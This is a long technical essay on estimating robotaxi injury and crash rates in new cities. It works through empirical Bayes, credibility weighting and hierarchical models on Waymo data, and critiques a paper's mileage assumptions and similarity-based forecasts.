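Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, says the company compares its performance in each new city with a proven baseline and looks for unusual local features. It says it finds fewer of these with every city. If so, the part of the risk sum that comes from unfamiliar scenarios is shrinking. However, the announcement gives no counts, and all five cities are in Texas or Florida, so they provide little evidence about winter driving.

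An operator can also remove a term from the sum by excluding a condition, such as snow, from its operational design domain, so that the condition's share of driving is zero. That works only if the cars recognize when snow has begun and can stop somewhere safe, and Popov notes that both detection and response can fail. The share then consists of the few miles driven between when snow starts and when the last car parks, and the fleet's past driving provides no crash rate for those miles either.

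## Pooling crash data across cities

Reweighting by scenario corrects only for the differences between cities that an analyst can measure. Others remain, such as the patience of local drivers or the timing of the traffic lights, and nobody can list them all before launch. The variation in crash rates across a fleet's existing cities gives some idea of how much these remaining differences matter. The average of those rates is a good forecast for the next city if they differ by little more than chance would explain, but only a rough one if they differ by much more.

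Complete pooling gives every city the same crash rate. No pooling estimates each city's rate from that city's data alone, so a new city has no estimate before launch. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It assumes that the cities' true rates cluster around a common average, and it uses the data to estimate both that average and how much the rates vary around it.

The estimated rate for Atlanta is 0.81 injury crashes per million miles with no pooling and 0.67 with complete pooling. The pooled estimate has a much narrower interval, but it is the fleet's average rate and applies to Atlanta only if Atlanta's rate equals that average.

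### The gamma-Poisson model

Partial pooling needs a distribution for the true rates of different cities. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Its density at a crash rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

and it has a mean of a/b and a variance of a/b². This is the prior for a city where the fleet has not yet driven.

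Suppose the fleet then has k crashes in m million miles there. By the Poisson formula, the probability of that count is proportional to λ^k × e^(−mλ). Multiplying the prior by this probability gives

λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+m)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + m in place of b. The prior therefore acts like a record of a crashes in b million miles, and the analyst simply adds the local record to it. The new estimate is

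(a + k) / (b + m) = Z × (k/m) + (1 − Z) × (a/b), where Z = m / (m + b)

The credibility weight Z is the local miles divided by the sum of the local miles and the prior miles. If the prior is worth b million miles, a city's own record gets half the weight once the fleet has driven b million miles there, regardless of how many crashes it has had.

The prior miles depend on how much true rates differ between cities. Dividing the gamma's mean by its variance gives

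b = average rate / between-city variance

If crash rates across cities average 0.67 per million miles with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior carries as much weight as 67 million miles of local driving. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it carries only as much weight as 2.7 million miles, because data from other cities then predict the new city's rate poorly and local data soon outweigh them.

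The gamma distribution is popular mainly because its algebra is simple. Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007), in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, recommend checking the distribution's shape in every application, since it affects how much weight each group's own record receives. They could do this with 59 kinds of train derailment, but four or five cities are too few for such a check.

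### Empirical Bayes in road safety

Estimating a and b from the records of other groups, instead of from judgment, is called empirical Bayes. Road engineers have long used it to correct for chance in crash counts when looking for dangerous sites. A junction with an unusually high count last year was probably unlucky as well as dangerous, and will tend to have fewer crashes next year even if nobody changes anything.

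The Highway Safety Manual's *Appendix to HSM Part C* (2009) describes the standard US procedure. It starts with a safety performance function, an equation that predicts a site's crashes from its traffic and type. For a rural four-way junction with traffic lights, the equation is

crashes per year = e^(−5.73) × A^0.60 × B^0.20

where A and B are the daily numbers of vehicles on the major and minor roads. With 4,000 and 2,000 vehicles, it predicts 2.15 crashes a year, which the engineer then adjusts for features such as turning lanes.

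The engineer uses the prediction as a prior and combines it with the site's own count. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives the example of a mile of rural road that was predicted to have four crashes a year but had 12. Given how much similar roads vary, the prior counts as five crashes in 1.25 years. Adding the 12 crashes from one year gives 17 in 2.25 years, or about 7.6 a year. This estimate is still above the average for similar roads, but by about 3.6 crashes a year instead of 8.

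The Highway Safety Manual writes the weight differently, using an overdispersion parameter that measures how much more crash counts vary than the Poisson model allows. This parameter equals 1/a in the gamma-Poisson model, so the two formulas give the same weight.

According to the manual, safety performance functions also need calibration before use in a new jurisdiction, because crash levels vary with climate, drivers, animals and crash-reporting rules. The calibration factor is the number of crashes observed at a set of local sites divided by the number predicted. In the manual's worked example, eight junctions had 43 crashes against a prediction of 45.6, for a factor of 0.94. Real calibrations should use 30 to 50 sites with at least 100 crashes a year in total, and the manual recommends repeating them every two or three years.

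Local calibration is probably the closest that established practice comes to moving a crash rate from one city to another, but a new fleet has too few crashes to calculate its own calibration factor. Waymo has had only 183 injury crashes in its history. Even if every reported crash counted, at about 5.6 per million miles, a fleet would need to drive 18 million miles a year in the new city to reach the manual's minimum. Local calibration can still improve the human benchmark before launch.

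Hauer's paper *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"* identifies other difficulties with the method as engineers then used it. The method required a very large reference population of similar sites, the choice of that population was partly arbitrary, and its members rarely matched the site in question. Hauer proposed estimating the average and variance by regression on each site's traits. That works with thousands of junctions, but the reference population for a robotaxi fleet is only a handful of cities.

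### Pooling across Ohio's roads

*Beyond Empirical Bayes*, published in May 2026, tested partial pooling on far more data than any robotaxi fleet has. The data cover 408,304 stretches of Ohio road and 2.9 million crashes from 2013 to 2025. The state had measured traffic on only 31% of the stretches, so the model estimates the missing traffic and the crash rates together. The model uses 120,468 of the stretches to keep the computation manageable, including every one with both crashes and a traffic count.

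This study groups roads into seven classes, from interstates to local streets. Complete pooling gives all classes the same baseline and the same effect of extra lanes, while partial pooling gives each class its own values, drawn toward a common average. The study compared the models by estimating how well each would predict a stretch of road left out of the data. Partial pooling scored 4,780 points higher on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 225, so the improvement was far larger than chance would explain.

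That is strong evidence against one rate for every class of road, but weaker evidence for the compromise, because the study did not include a model with no pooling. The paper omits that model because estimates for seven classes with so much data would gain little from pooling. Separate estimates would presumably have done almost as well. A new city, by contrast, has little data of its own and few other cities to draw on.

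The benefit of pooling data is easier to see on individual stretches of road. On stretches with little traffic, the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of raw crash rates was 4 to 23 times as large as on the busiest stretches. The model's estimates varied much less and moved closer to the raw rates as traffic accumulated, as they should under credibility weighting.

How the model measured exposure mattered even more than pooling. The first version treated crashes as proportional to road length and gave traffic the same effect on every class of road. It predicted 1.4 to 1.6 times as many crashes as occurred on the busiest roads. Estimating these effects from the data, with a separate traffic effect for each class, improved the score by another 9,394 points. In the final model, doubling a road's traffic raises its crashes by only 40% to 62%. If robotaxis follow a similar pattern, their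 crashes per mile will depend on how busy the streets are, and pooling alone won't correct for that.

### From four cities to Atlanta

Insurers independently developed a similar method. They had long set premiums by averaging a customer's own claims with those of similar customers, and in the 1960s actuaries gave the practice a mathematical basis. The Bühlmann-Straub formula of 1970 gives a customer's own record the weight w/(w + K), where w is exposure and K is the average variance within each customer's record divided by the variance between customers. With cities in place of customers and Poisson crash counts, the variance within a record, per million miles, equals the crash rate, so K is the average crash rate divided by the variance between cities, the same as b.

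In the four cities other than Atlanta, Waymo had 176 any-injury crashes in 262.7 million miles, an average of 0.670 per million miles. The crash counts come from Waymo's published rates, which are rounded, but only one whole number of crashes fits each rate.

The next step is to separate real differences between cities from chance. Let rᵢ be the rate in city i and mᵢ its million miles, with r the average rate, M the total miles and C the number of cities. The spread between the cities is

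S = Σ mᵢ × (rᵢ − r)²

If all the cities had the same true rate, S would average (C − 1) × r. Any excess is an estimate of real variation:

between-city variance = (S − (C − 1) × r) / (M − Σ mᵢ² / M)

This is a method-of-moments estimate, which matches the spread in the data to the spread the model predicts. For the four cities S is 4.02, and chance alone would produce 2.01 on average. Dividing the difference by 185.7 gives a variance of 0.0108, or a standard deviation of 0.104 crashes per million miles.

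The prior therefore carries as much information as about 62 million miles of driving (0.670/0.0108) with 41.4 crashes. Without any data from Atlanta, the model forecasts 0.67 crashes per million miles there, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.89. For the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven in the city, it predicts 5.8 crashes, with a 95% chance of between 2 and 11.

Waymo had seven. The forecast passed, but the test was easy, since a true rate of 1.0 would usually have passed it too. Adding the local record gives

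(41.4 + 7) / (61.8 + 8.6) = 0.69

with an interval of 0.51 to 0.89. Atlanta's own rate of 0.81 has a credibility weight of 0.12. At a million miles a month, a fleet would need about five years for its local record to get half the weight.

The same prior can be applied to every city, although the first four also helped to create it.

| City | Own rate | Credibility weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
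| Phoenix | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Austin has the lowest crash rate when each city is estimated separately, but not after pooling. Its eleven crashes are too few to establish that it is safer than Phoenix, so pooling moves its estimate most of the way to the average across cities.

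These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if the average and the between-city variance were known. Quigley and colleagues call such intervals "naive". Allowing for uncertainty in the average raises the standard deviation of the Atlanta forecast from 0.10 to about 0.13. Uncertainty in the between-city variance has a much larger effect.

### How poorly four cities determine the variance

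If all four cities had the same true rate, chance would still produce a spread this wide about one time in nine, so the between-city standard deviation could be zero. The data are also compatible with values up to about 0.55, more than five times the estimate.

Nearly all of the estimated variance comes from Los Angeles. Without it, the other three cities differ less than chance alone would produce on average, and the formula gives a negative variance. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which results in complete pooling. Adding Atlanta to the original four cities, as an analyst would when forecasting a sixth, lowers the standard deviation to 0.087 and makes the prior equivalent to 89 million miles of driving, up from 62 million.

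The choice of formula can affect the result as much as the choice of cities. Quigley and colleagues use a different method-of-moments estimate, which gives the largest fleets more influence. For Waymo's four cities, it produces a slightly negative variance, which leads to complete pooling, while the other formula gives a prior worth 62 million miles. Both formulas approach the true variance as data accumulate.

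Even data from many groups may leave the weight of the prior uncertain. Quigley and colleagues, who grouped derailments into 59 kinds, estimated a prior equivalent to 595 million train miles of data by one method and 832 million by another. The 95% region for the first estimate ran from about 300 million to 2.5 billion.

The next table repeats the Atlanta calculation with other values of the between-city standard deviation.

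| Standard deviation | Prior worth, million miles | Forecast interval before launch | Weight on Atlanta's record | Estimate after 7 crashes | Interval after 7 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half) | 247 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| 0.10 (as estimated) | 62 | 0.48 to 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
| 0.21 (double) | 15 | 0.33 to 1.14 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 to 1.10 |
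| 0.55 (upper limit) | 2.2 | 0.05 to 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.35 to 1.39 |

Doubling the standard deviation divides the prior miles by four and triples the weight on Atlanta's own record. The estimate rises only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72, but only because Atlanta's rate is close to the average. The upper limit rises from 0.89 to 1.10. Both limits are far below Atlanta's human benchmark of 6.44, so a regulator comparing Waymo with that benchmark can ignore the difference, but it matters to an insurer setting a premium.

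When a city starts badly, the estimate itself becomes sensitive to the assumed standard deviation between cities. Suppose a fleet has six injury crashes in its first 2 million miles in a new city. At the four-city average, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 400, so something may well be wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the estimate rises only from 0.67 to 0.74 crashes per million miles. With 0.21 it rises to 0.94, and with 0.55 to 1.8. An analyst who assumes that cities are nearly alike will therefore give too little weight to strong early evidence that one of them is different.

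For rarer outcomes, the data provide even less information about the variance. Airbag crash rates in the four cities are closer together than chance would usually make them, so the formula gives a negative variance. It also gives a negative variance for serious injuries. One workaround is to assume that serious crashes vary between cities by the same proportion as injury crashes. The prior for serious crashes would then be worth about 3.6 billion miles, which is a lot of weight for a prior based on three serious crashes, and no local record would change the estimate for decades.

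### When the mileage is wrong

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies the Bühlmann-Straub formula to 648 crashes, including minor ones, that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. The credibility weight, which is the weight given to a city's own crash rate rather than the pooled rate, ranges from 0.12 in Austin to 0.46 in Phoenix. The formula lowers Austin's rate from 10.15 to 6.12 crashes per million miles and raises Phoenix's from 2.90 to 4.37. An error in a city's mileage looks the same as a real difference in its crash rate.

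Those weights imply a prior equivalent to about 56 million miles of driving, which is close to the figure for injury crashes, but the similarity is a coincidence. The paper estimates the variance within each city from that city's separate records for each software version and quarter. The resulting weights imply a variance about 25 times what the Poisson model predicts. With the Poisson variance, the same city totals would give a prior equivalent to less than a million miles and weights of 0.91 to 0.98, so an analyst would leave Austin's rate of 10.15 almost unchanged.

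Austin's rate of 10.2 is probably much too high. The paper had no mileage by city for its study period, so it divided an estimated 116 million miles according to each city's share of Waymo's driving through December 2025. That gave Phoenix 40% of the miles and Austin 6%. But newer services were growing faster, and Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix had only about 26% of the miles in the first half of 2026 and Austin 11%. If those shares applied to the whole period, Phoenix's rate would be 4.5 and Austin's 5.7, and the four cities' rates would range from 4.5 to 7.0 instead of 2.9 to 10.2.

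The same problem affects the paper's test of pooling, which predicts each city's crashes from the other three. Complete pooling does very badly, mainly because of Phoenix, where the average of the other cities implies about 345 crashes and Waymo reported 134. On a logarithmic score where higher is better, complete pooling gets −133, and a partial-pooling model that treats the cities as exchangeable gets −28. The abstract mistakenly describes this as a victory over "no pooling", which can't predict crashes in a city that is missing from the data. Better mileage figures would probably narrow the gap, but partial pooling should still do better because it allows for differences between cities.

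### Choosing a prior for the variance

A full Bayesian analysis gives the between-city standard deviation its own prior instead of using a single estimate. The forecast then averages over plausible values of that standard deviation, which improves on the naive interval. With only four cities, though, the forecast depends heavily on the prior.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* models the standard deviation of the logarithm of the crash rate with a half-normal distribution, which is a bell curve cut at zero to keep only positive values. A standard deviation of 0.5 means that a typical city is within a factor of about 1.65 of the average. The paper reduced the distribution's scale from the common default of 1 to 0.5 because the default gave forecasts for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude. The model also estimates the effects of six city features from the same four cities, which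 helps explain the wide forecasts.

The effect of the prior is easier to see in a simpler model without those features. The table gives approximate forecasts for a new city, based on Waymo's injury crashes in the first four cities.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | What it assumes about cities | 95% forecast interval, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly alike | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| 0.5 | May differ by half or more | 0.33 to 1.3 |
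| 1 | May differ several times over | 0.27 to 1.6 |

All three forecasts use the same crashes and miles and center on about 0.67. The upper limit nearly doubles from the first row to the last because four cities are too few to rule out a large spread between cities, so the prior determines how much probability a large spread gets.

Human crash rates can help guide the choice of scale. The logarithms of Waymo's human benchmark rates for its five areas have a standard deviation of about 0.56. The fleet's own rates have varied much less so far. A scale of 0.5 seems a reasonable starting point because it allows for a spread similar to the human one without making it the most likely case. The evidence needed to justify a scale of 0.1 doesn't yet exist. The analyst should choose the scale before looking at the new city's crashes and also publish the forecast under at least one alternative.

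### Cities that an operator chose

Every version of partial pooling described here assumes that the cities are exchangeable, so the new city is like another random draw from the same population. Under that assumption, the spread among past cities reasonably indicates how far the new city might be from the average.

Operators consider weather, roads, demand and local law when choosing cities, and they have good reason to begin where their system works best. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, for example. If an operator enters easier cities first, each new one will tend to be harder than the average of those before it, and the pooled forecast will be too low. The forecast interval will also be too narrow, because cities chosen for similar reasons will differ less than cities in general.

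The bias could also go the other way. An operator may wait to enter a difficult city until its software is ready, and a service that opens later starts with better software than earlier services had. Waymo's record doesn't show a simple progression from easy cities to hard ones, at least judged by human crash rates. Phoenix has the lowest human benchmark of the five areas and San Francisco the highest, yet both are among the cities where Waymo has driven most.

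The Highway Safety Manual tells engineers to choose calibration sites without regard to their crash counts, at random if practical. Fleet data may not meet this standard, even after launch, because an operator is likely to expand where the service goes well and hold back where it doesn't. The cities with the most miles may therefore be those with the fewest problems. If so, even leaving out cities with few miles could bias the pool slightly. Waymo left out two such cities, Atlanta and Mountain View, California, in its data through March 2025.

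The definition of the pool is open to abuse too. Quigley and colleagues warn that adding very rare hazards that have never occurred would lower the average and, with it, the estimate for every other hazard. An operator could similarly lower its crash estimates by counting a dozen quiet suburbs as separate cities. They suggest having experts decide what belongs in the pool, for reasons that don't depend on the crash counts, before applying the formula.

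For a city that clearly differs from the pool, adjusting for the known differences may not be enough, so an analyst should also assume a larger standard deviation. With the estimated standard deviation, a forecast for Minneapolis would have an upper limit of 0.89 injury crashes per million miles, the same as Atlanta's before launch. Doubling the standard deviation raises that limit to 1.14, but the forecast is still centered on 0.67, the average of four cities without snow.

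## Giving more weight to similar cities

An analyst who treats cities as exchangeable gives every past mile the same weight in a forecast for Denver, whether the fleet drove it in Phoenix or in San Francisco. But Phoenix, like Denver, has a grid of wide arterial roads and relatively few pedestrians, while San Francisco is dense and hilly and has many more pedestrians. If those features affect how often the cars crash, the analyst should give more weight to the miles driven in Phoenix.

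A model can give more weight to similar cities by letting their crash rates be correlated. If Phoenix's crash rate turns out higher than expected, the forecast for Denver then rises more than the forecast for Boston. It is hard to decide how strong each correlation should be when only a handful of cities have a record. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang tries to estimate the correlations from maps.

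### City effects and software effects

Jang fits the model to the same 648 crashes and estimated 116 million driverless miles as the credibility weights in the previous section. San Francisco had 254 of the crashes, Los Angeles 186, Phoenix 134 and Austin 74. The model sorts the crashes by city, software release and quarter, and assumes that each count follows a Poisson distribution. The logarithm of the crash rate is a sum:

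log λ = β₀ + x·β + α + γ + δ

The intercept β₀ is a common baseline. The term x·β covers the six measured features of the city, such as intersection density, rain and night driving. The city effect α covers the city's other differences, and γ is the effect of the software release. The last term, δ, captures unusually good or bad performance by a release in one city, which might occur if engineers developed it mainly on Phoenix's streets and then deployed it in San Francisco.

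The sum is the logarithm of the crash rate, so each effect multiplies the rate. A city effect of 0.1 raises it by about 10%, and a software effect of 0.7 roughly doubles it. Each of the three kinds of effect has a bell-curve prior centered on zero, and the model estimates the spread of each prior along with everything else. The fit produces 3,000 plausible sets of values instead of one.

### Similarity learned from maps

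The model still needs a measure of how similar two cities are. For each map cell, Jang adds land use and fatal crashes to the data on roads, population and commuting. A small neural network turns each cell's data into 32 numbers, which act as coordinates. Training moves cells with similar crash rates for human drivers closer together and the others farther apart.

At each step, the training program pairs a cell i with a partner p whose human crash rate is within 10% of its own, and adjusts the network to reduce

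−log [ exp(sim(i, p) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(i, k) / 0.1) ]

where sim measures how closely two cells' coordinates line up, and the sum runs over all the other cells k in the batch. The loss is small when the partner is much closer to cell i than the rest are. No Waymo crashes enter this step.

A city's coordinates are the average of its cells' coordinates, weighted by area. For two cities a distance d apart, the similarity is

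S = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

which equals 1 for identical cities and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. Jang chose ℓ so that the median pair among the seven cities has a similarity of 0.5. The values are therefore relative to those seven and would change if the list did.

Austin and Phoenix are the most similar pair, at 0.91. Denver belongs with them in a group of spread-out cities with arterial grids, and its similarity is 0.76 to Austin and 0.74 to Phoenix. Boston (0.87) and Miami (0.80) are similar to San Francisco. Los Angeles is between the two groups, and its similarity to each of the other three cities in the crash data is between 0.53 and 0.60.

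These sensible-looking groups are based on similarity in human crash risk, which has so far been a poor predictor of Waymo's crash rate. Jang acknowledges that the network may not capture hazards specific to automated driving, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Weighting cells by area also gives a quiet suburb as much influence as a downtown of the same size, although the fleet will drive far more downtown. Neither the map features nor the six city features include snow, which is probably the most obvious difference between driving in Phoenix and driving in Denver.

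### From past cities to a new one

Jang puts the similarities into the model with a Gaussian process, a prior under which the city effects jointly follow a bell curve and similar cities tend to have similar effects. The covariance between two cities' effects is σ² times their similarity, where σ is the typical size of a city effect. For a new city, the city effect then has

mean = sᵀ S⁻¹ α

variance = σ² × (1 − sᵀ S⁻¹ s)

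Here α lists the effects of the past cities, S is the table of similarities among them, and s lists the new city's similarity to each. The product sᵀ S⁻¹ gives each past city a weight. A new city unlike any past city gets a mean of zero and the full variance σ², as it would under exchangeability.

With only two past cities, the weight on city 1 is (s₁ − r × s₂) / (1 − r²), where r is the similarity between the two cities and s₁ and s₂ are their similarities to the new city. For Denver, this gives Phoenix a weight of 0.28 and Austin 0.50. If both had crash rates 50% above what their features predicted, Denver's forecast would rise by about 37%.

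Austin and Phoenix are almost equally similar to Denver, but Phoenix gets a much smaller weight because it is so like Austin that it adds little information. With Austin alone, the uncertainty about Denver's city effect would be 65% of σ, and adding Phoenix reduces it only to 64%. For the same reason, ten cities nearly identical to Phoenix would help a forecaster far less than ten varied cities.

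Jang argues that an insurer could show a regulator these weights to explain which cities a proposed premium depends on. That would be useful, but the weights make little difference in this fit because the estimated city effects are all close to zero. They are −0.02 for San Francisco, −0.01 for Phoenix, 0.09 for Los Angeles and 0.07 for Austin, each with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Using the Phoenix and Austin values in the two-city example raises Denver's forecast by 3%.

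### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang forecasts the rate of reported crashes, including minor ones, in three cities outside the data. The last three columns of the table show the revised forecast after a hypothetical first million miles with zero, one or three crashes. To revise each forecast, Jang weighted each simulated crash rate by the Poisson probability of that many crashes at that rate, then took the weighted median.

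| City | Most similar past city | Median forecast, per million miles | 95% interval | After 0 crashes | After 1 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.76 |

The forecasts update as they should. Miami has the widest interval before launch, so its forecast moves most when data arrive, and Denver's moves least. But Miami's upper limit is about 250 times its lower limit, which is too wide a range to help set a premium or decide on a permit.

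Jang attributes the order of the interval widths to how similar each city is to past ones and how much experience there is in its closest match. The table doesn't support that explanation. Denver has the narrowest interval, even though it has the lowest similarity to its closest match, Austin, which is the city with the fewest miles.

The six measured features probably explain more. Four cities can't determine six coefficients, so the estimates depend mostly on the priors. Each coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.5 before the fit and still had 0.34 to 0.47 afterward. The fit associates more night driving with fewer crashes, the opposite of the pattern among human drivers, but the margin of error includes no effect. The further a new city's features are from those of the four past cities, the more this uncertainty widens its forecast.

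### Leaving out one city at a time

The natural way to test a model's forecasts for new cities is leave-one-city-out testing. The analyst fits the model to all the cities but one, forecasts the missing city's crash count from the miles driven there, and records the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual count. The analyst repeats this for each city and adds up the results, with a higher total being better. If two models' totals differ by 1, the better model gave the actual counts, taken together, about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

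Jang compared five models. One uses a single rate for every city, and another treats the cities as exchangeable. The other three use similarities based on the raw city features, on human crash rates alone, or on the neural network.

| City left out | Single rate | Exchangeable | Raw features | Human crash rates | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −17.0 | −6.6 | −6.8 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
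| Phoenix | −86.9 | −5.8 | −5.9 | −5.9 | −6.0 |
| Los Angeles | −13.4 | −7.6 | −8.0 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
| Austin | −15.9 | −8.2 | −9.6 | −8.4 | −9.8 |
| Total | −133.2 | −28.2 | −30.2 | −29.6 | −30.2 |

All four partial-pooling models easily beat the single rate, but giving more weight to similar cities does no better than treating all cities as exchangeable. The neural network's total is about 2 below the exchangeable model's, and it wins only in Los Angeles. Jang found that the order of the four models changed when the same calculation was rerun with different random numbers, so the results are best read as a tie.

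Most of the neural network's deficit comes from Austin. Austin's closest match is Phoenix, but Austin has the highest crash rate in Jang's data and Phoenix has the lowest. If both rates were right, this would be a serious failure of the similarity measure.

Jang tested whether a tie was to be expected by simulating crash data in which city effects followed the learned similarities. With four cities and 648 crashes, the neural network's median advantage over the exchangeable model was 1.65, but about a quarter of the simulated datasets showed no advantage. More crashes per city hardly help, because the main source of noise is which four cities are in the data.

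Jang then fixed the count at about 40 crashes per city and added invented cities. With about twelve, the neural network beat the raw-feature model in 80% of runs, but it would take more if the learned similarities were only partly right rather than exactly right.

Even with twelve cities, one win by the network would be modest evidence that the similarities are real. When Jang simulated cities with no similarity structure, the network won about as often as expected by chance, or less. If chance means half the time, the network is only about 1.6 times as likely to win when the similarities are real as when they are not.

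Waymo may soon have enough cities for a better test. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that the company had begun opening its service to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities. But Waymo publishes mileage for only five areas. At about five reported crashes per million miles, a city needs about 8 million miles to reach 40 crashes, and Atlanta, the smallest of the five, has only just passed that.

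### Forecasts without the software effect

A more basic problem is that all three forecasts are far below every rate in the data. Waymo's reported crash rates in Jang's four cities range from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Denver is supposed to resemble Phoenix and Austin most, and any sensible average of their rates would fall between 2.9 and 10.2, but Denver's forecast is 0.98.

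The cause seems to be a missing term. For a new city, Jang's formula is

λ = exp(β₀ + x·β + α)

without the software effect γ. The intercept is 0.02, so a city with average features and no city effect gets a rate of e^0.02, or 1.02 crashes per million miles. The release behind about 99% of the crashes has a software effect of 1.81. Including it gives e^1.83, or 6.2, which is close to the overall rate of 5.6.

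Leaving out γ means forecasting for an average release. The three release labels in the data have effects of 1.81, −0.82 and −0.96, which average almost zero. The two releases with negative effects get two thirds of the weight in that average, though together they account for only about 1% of the crashes. A new city would presumably get the release that most of the fleet uses, whose effect is 1.81. Multiplying the published medians by e^1.81 gives about 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver.

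The intervals can't be multiplied in the same way. Because nearly all the crashes come from one release, the data constrain the sum of the intercept and that release's effect much more tightly than either part alone. The intercept alone has a 95% range of about 0.23 to 4.4, which is proportionally almost as wide as Denver's whole interval. Adding the missing effect would therefore probably narrow the forecast intervals as well as raise the forecasts.

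The starting estimate also affects how the forecast is updated. Jang presents one crash in the first million miles as an ordinary result and three as a bad one. But if the true rate were 6 crashes per million miles, three or fewer would happen only about 15% of the time, and none about once in 400. After three crashes, Jang's forecast for Denver rises from 0.98 to 1.76, whereas an analyst who started from 6 would lower the estimate.

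An insurer would also need to convert reported crashes into claims. Jang puts Waymo's rate at about 0.43 liability claims per million miles, based on an earlier study that found 11 claims in 25.3 million miles. That is roughly one claim for every 13 reported crashes. A forecast of 0.98 is about six times too low as an estimate of crashes, though an insurer might mistake it for a cautious estimate of claims.

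### Two credibility weights for Austin

Austin's credibility weight also has two very different values. The Bühlmann-Straub formula gives 0.115, which lowers the city's rate from 10.15 to 6.12. The hierarchical model has its own approximate formula,

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where N is the number of crashes and τ is the standard deviation of the city effects. With Austin's 74 crashes and the fitted value of 0.38, Z is 0.91, and Austin's estimate would stay near 9.6. Under the first calculation, a city's own record gets half the weight after 56 million miles. Under the second, it gets half the weight after seven crashes, or little more than a million miles.

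As Jang says, the second formula has the same shape as the first. The two would give similar answers if crashes within a city varied only as much as the Poisson model predicts. The hierarchical formula assumes they do, but the Bühlmann-Straub weights use the measured variance between quarters and releases, which is about 25 times the Poisson variance.

With the extra variance, Austin's 74 crashes carry about as much information as three independent ones. The Poisson formula gives a 95% interval of 8.0 to 12.7 for Austin's rate, well above the pooled estimate of 6.12. Under that formula, if the true rate were 6.12, the chance of 74 or more crashes in Austin's estimated miles would be less than 1 in 20,000. The extra variance makes the interval five times as wide, from near zero to about 22, so 6.12 is quite plausible.

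Some of that variance could be real, because a poor software release might raise the crash rate for a whole quarter. The analyst would then learn little about the city's long-run rate from thousands of extra miles in the same quarter. But the hierarchical model already has a term for software, so the analyst can remove the differences between releases first. The Bühlmann-Straub calculation instead treats them as noise in the city's record, and so gives that record less weight than it would have if they were removed.

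Some of the variance may also come from errors in estimated mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by release, so calculating a crash rate for each release requires estimating its miles. The fitted effects imply that the dominant release's crash rate is 14 to 16 times that of the other two. Those two releases might have been much safer, or they might have driven far fewer miles than the calculation assumed.

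### Too few miles for Austin

The mileage by city has a similar weakness. Jang divided the miles by each city's share of the cumulative total, which gave Austin only 7.3 million miles for the study period although its mileage was growing fast. Austin's total almost doubled between December 2025 and June 2026, from 10.7 million to 21.1 million miles, while Phoenix's grew by a third.

The trade site EVMagz also gives Waymo's mileage by city through June 2025, including 3.2 million miles in Austin. Waymo therefore drove another 7.5 million miles there in the second half of 2025, more than Jang allowed for the whole ten months.

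These dated totals allow a closer estimate than we would get by applying the 2026 shares to the whole period. To cover July 2025 through April 2026, the table adds each city's growth in the second half of 2025 to two thirds of its growth in the first half of 2026.

| City | Jang's miles (millions) | Miles from dated totals (millions) | Jang's crash rate | Revised crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
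| San Francisco | 36.4 | 43 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 38 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 41 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 14 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| All four | 116 | 136 | 5.6 | 4.8 |

The revised total is above the 100 to 130 million miles that Jang considered plausible, but it fits Waymo's report of more than 220 million miles in five areas through March 2026. The revision also removes most of Austin's apparent danger. If crash counts within each city vary by chance according to the Poisson model, the standard deviation in crash rates between cities falls from 50% of the average rate to 22%.

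The correction also helps the similarity measure, because Austin and Phoenix, the most similar pair, now differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.5. The neural network lost most of its points on Austin, so it could well do better with the revised miles, but someone would have to rerun the test to find out.

The crash count may need correcting too. Jang included all crashes in which the automated system was engaged, some of which may have had a test driver aboard, but the miles are driverless only. In about a quarter of the Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Teoh and colleagues examined, someone was in the driver's seat or the operator wasn't recorded as absent. That share is probably smaller now, but such crashes could still inflate the rate in cities where Waymo does a lot of testing.

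### Simpler ways to choose comparison cities

An analyst with five cities doesn't need a neural network to use similarity. A simple method is to give each past city a weight between 0 and 1 and then calculate

forecast = Σ (sᵢ × kᵢ) / Σ (sᵢ × mᵢ)

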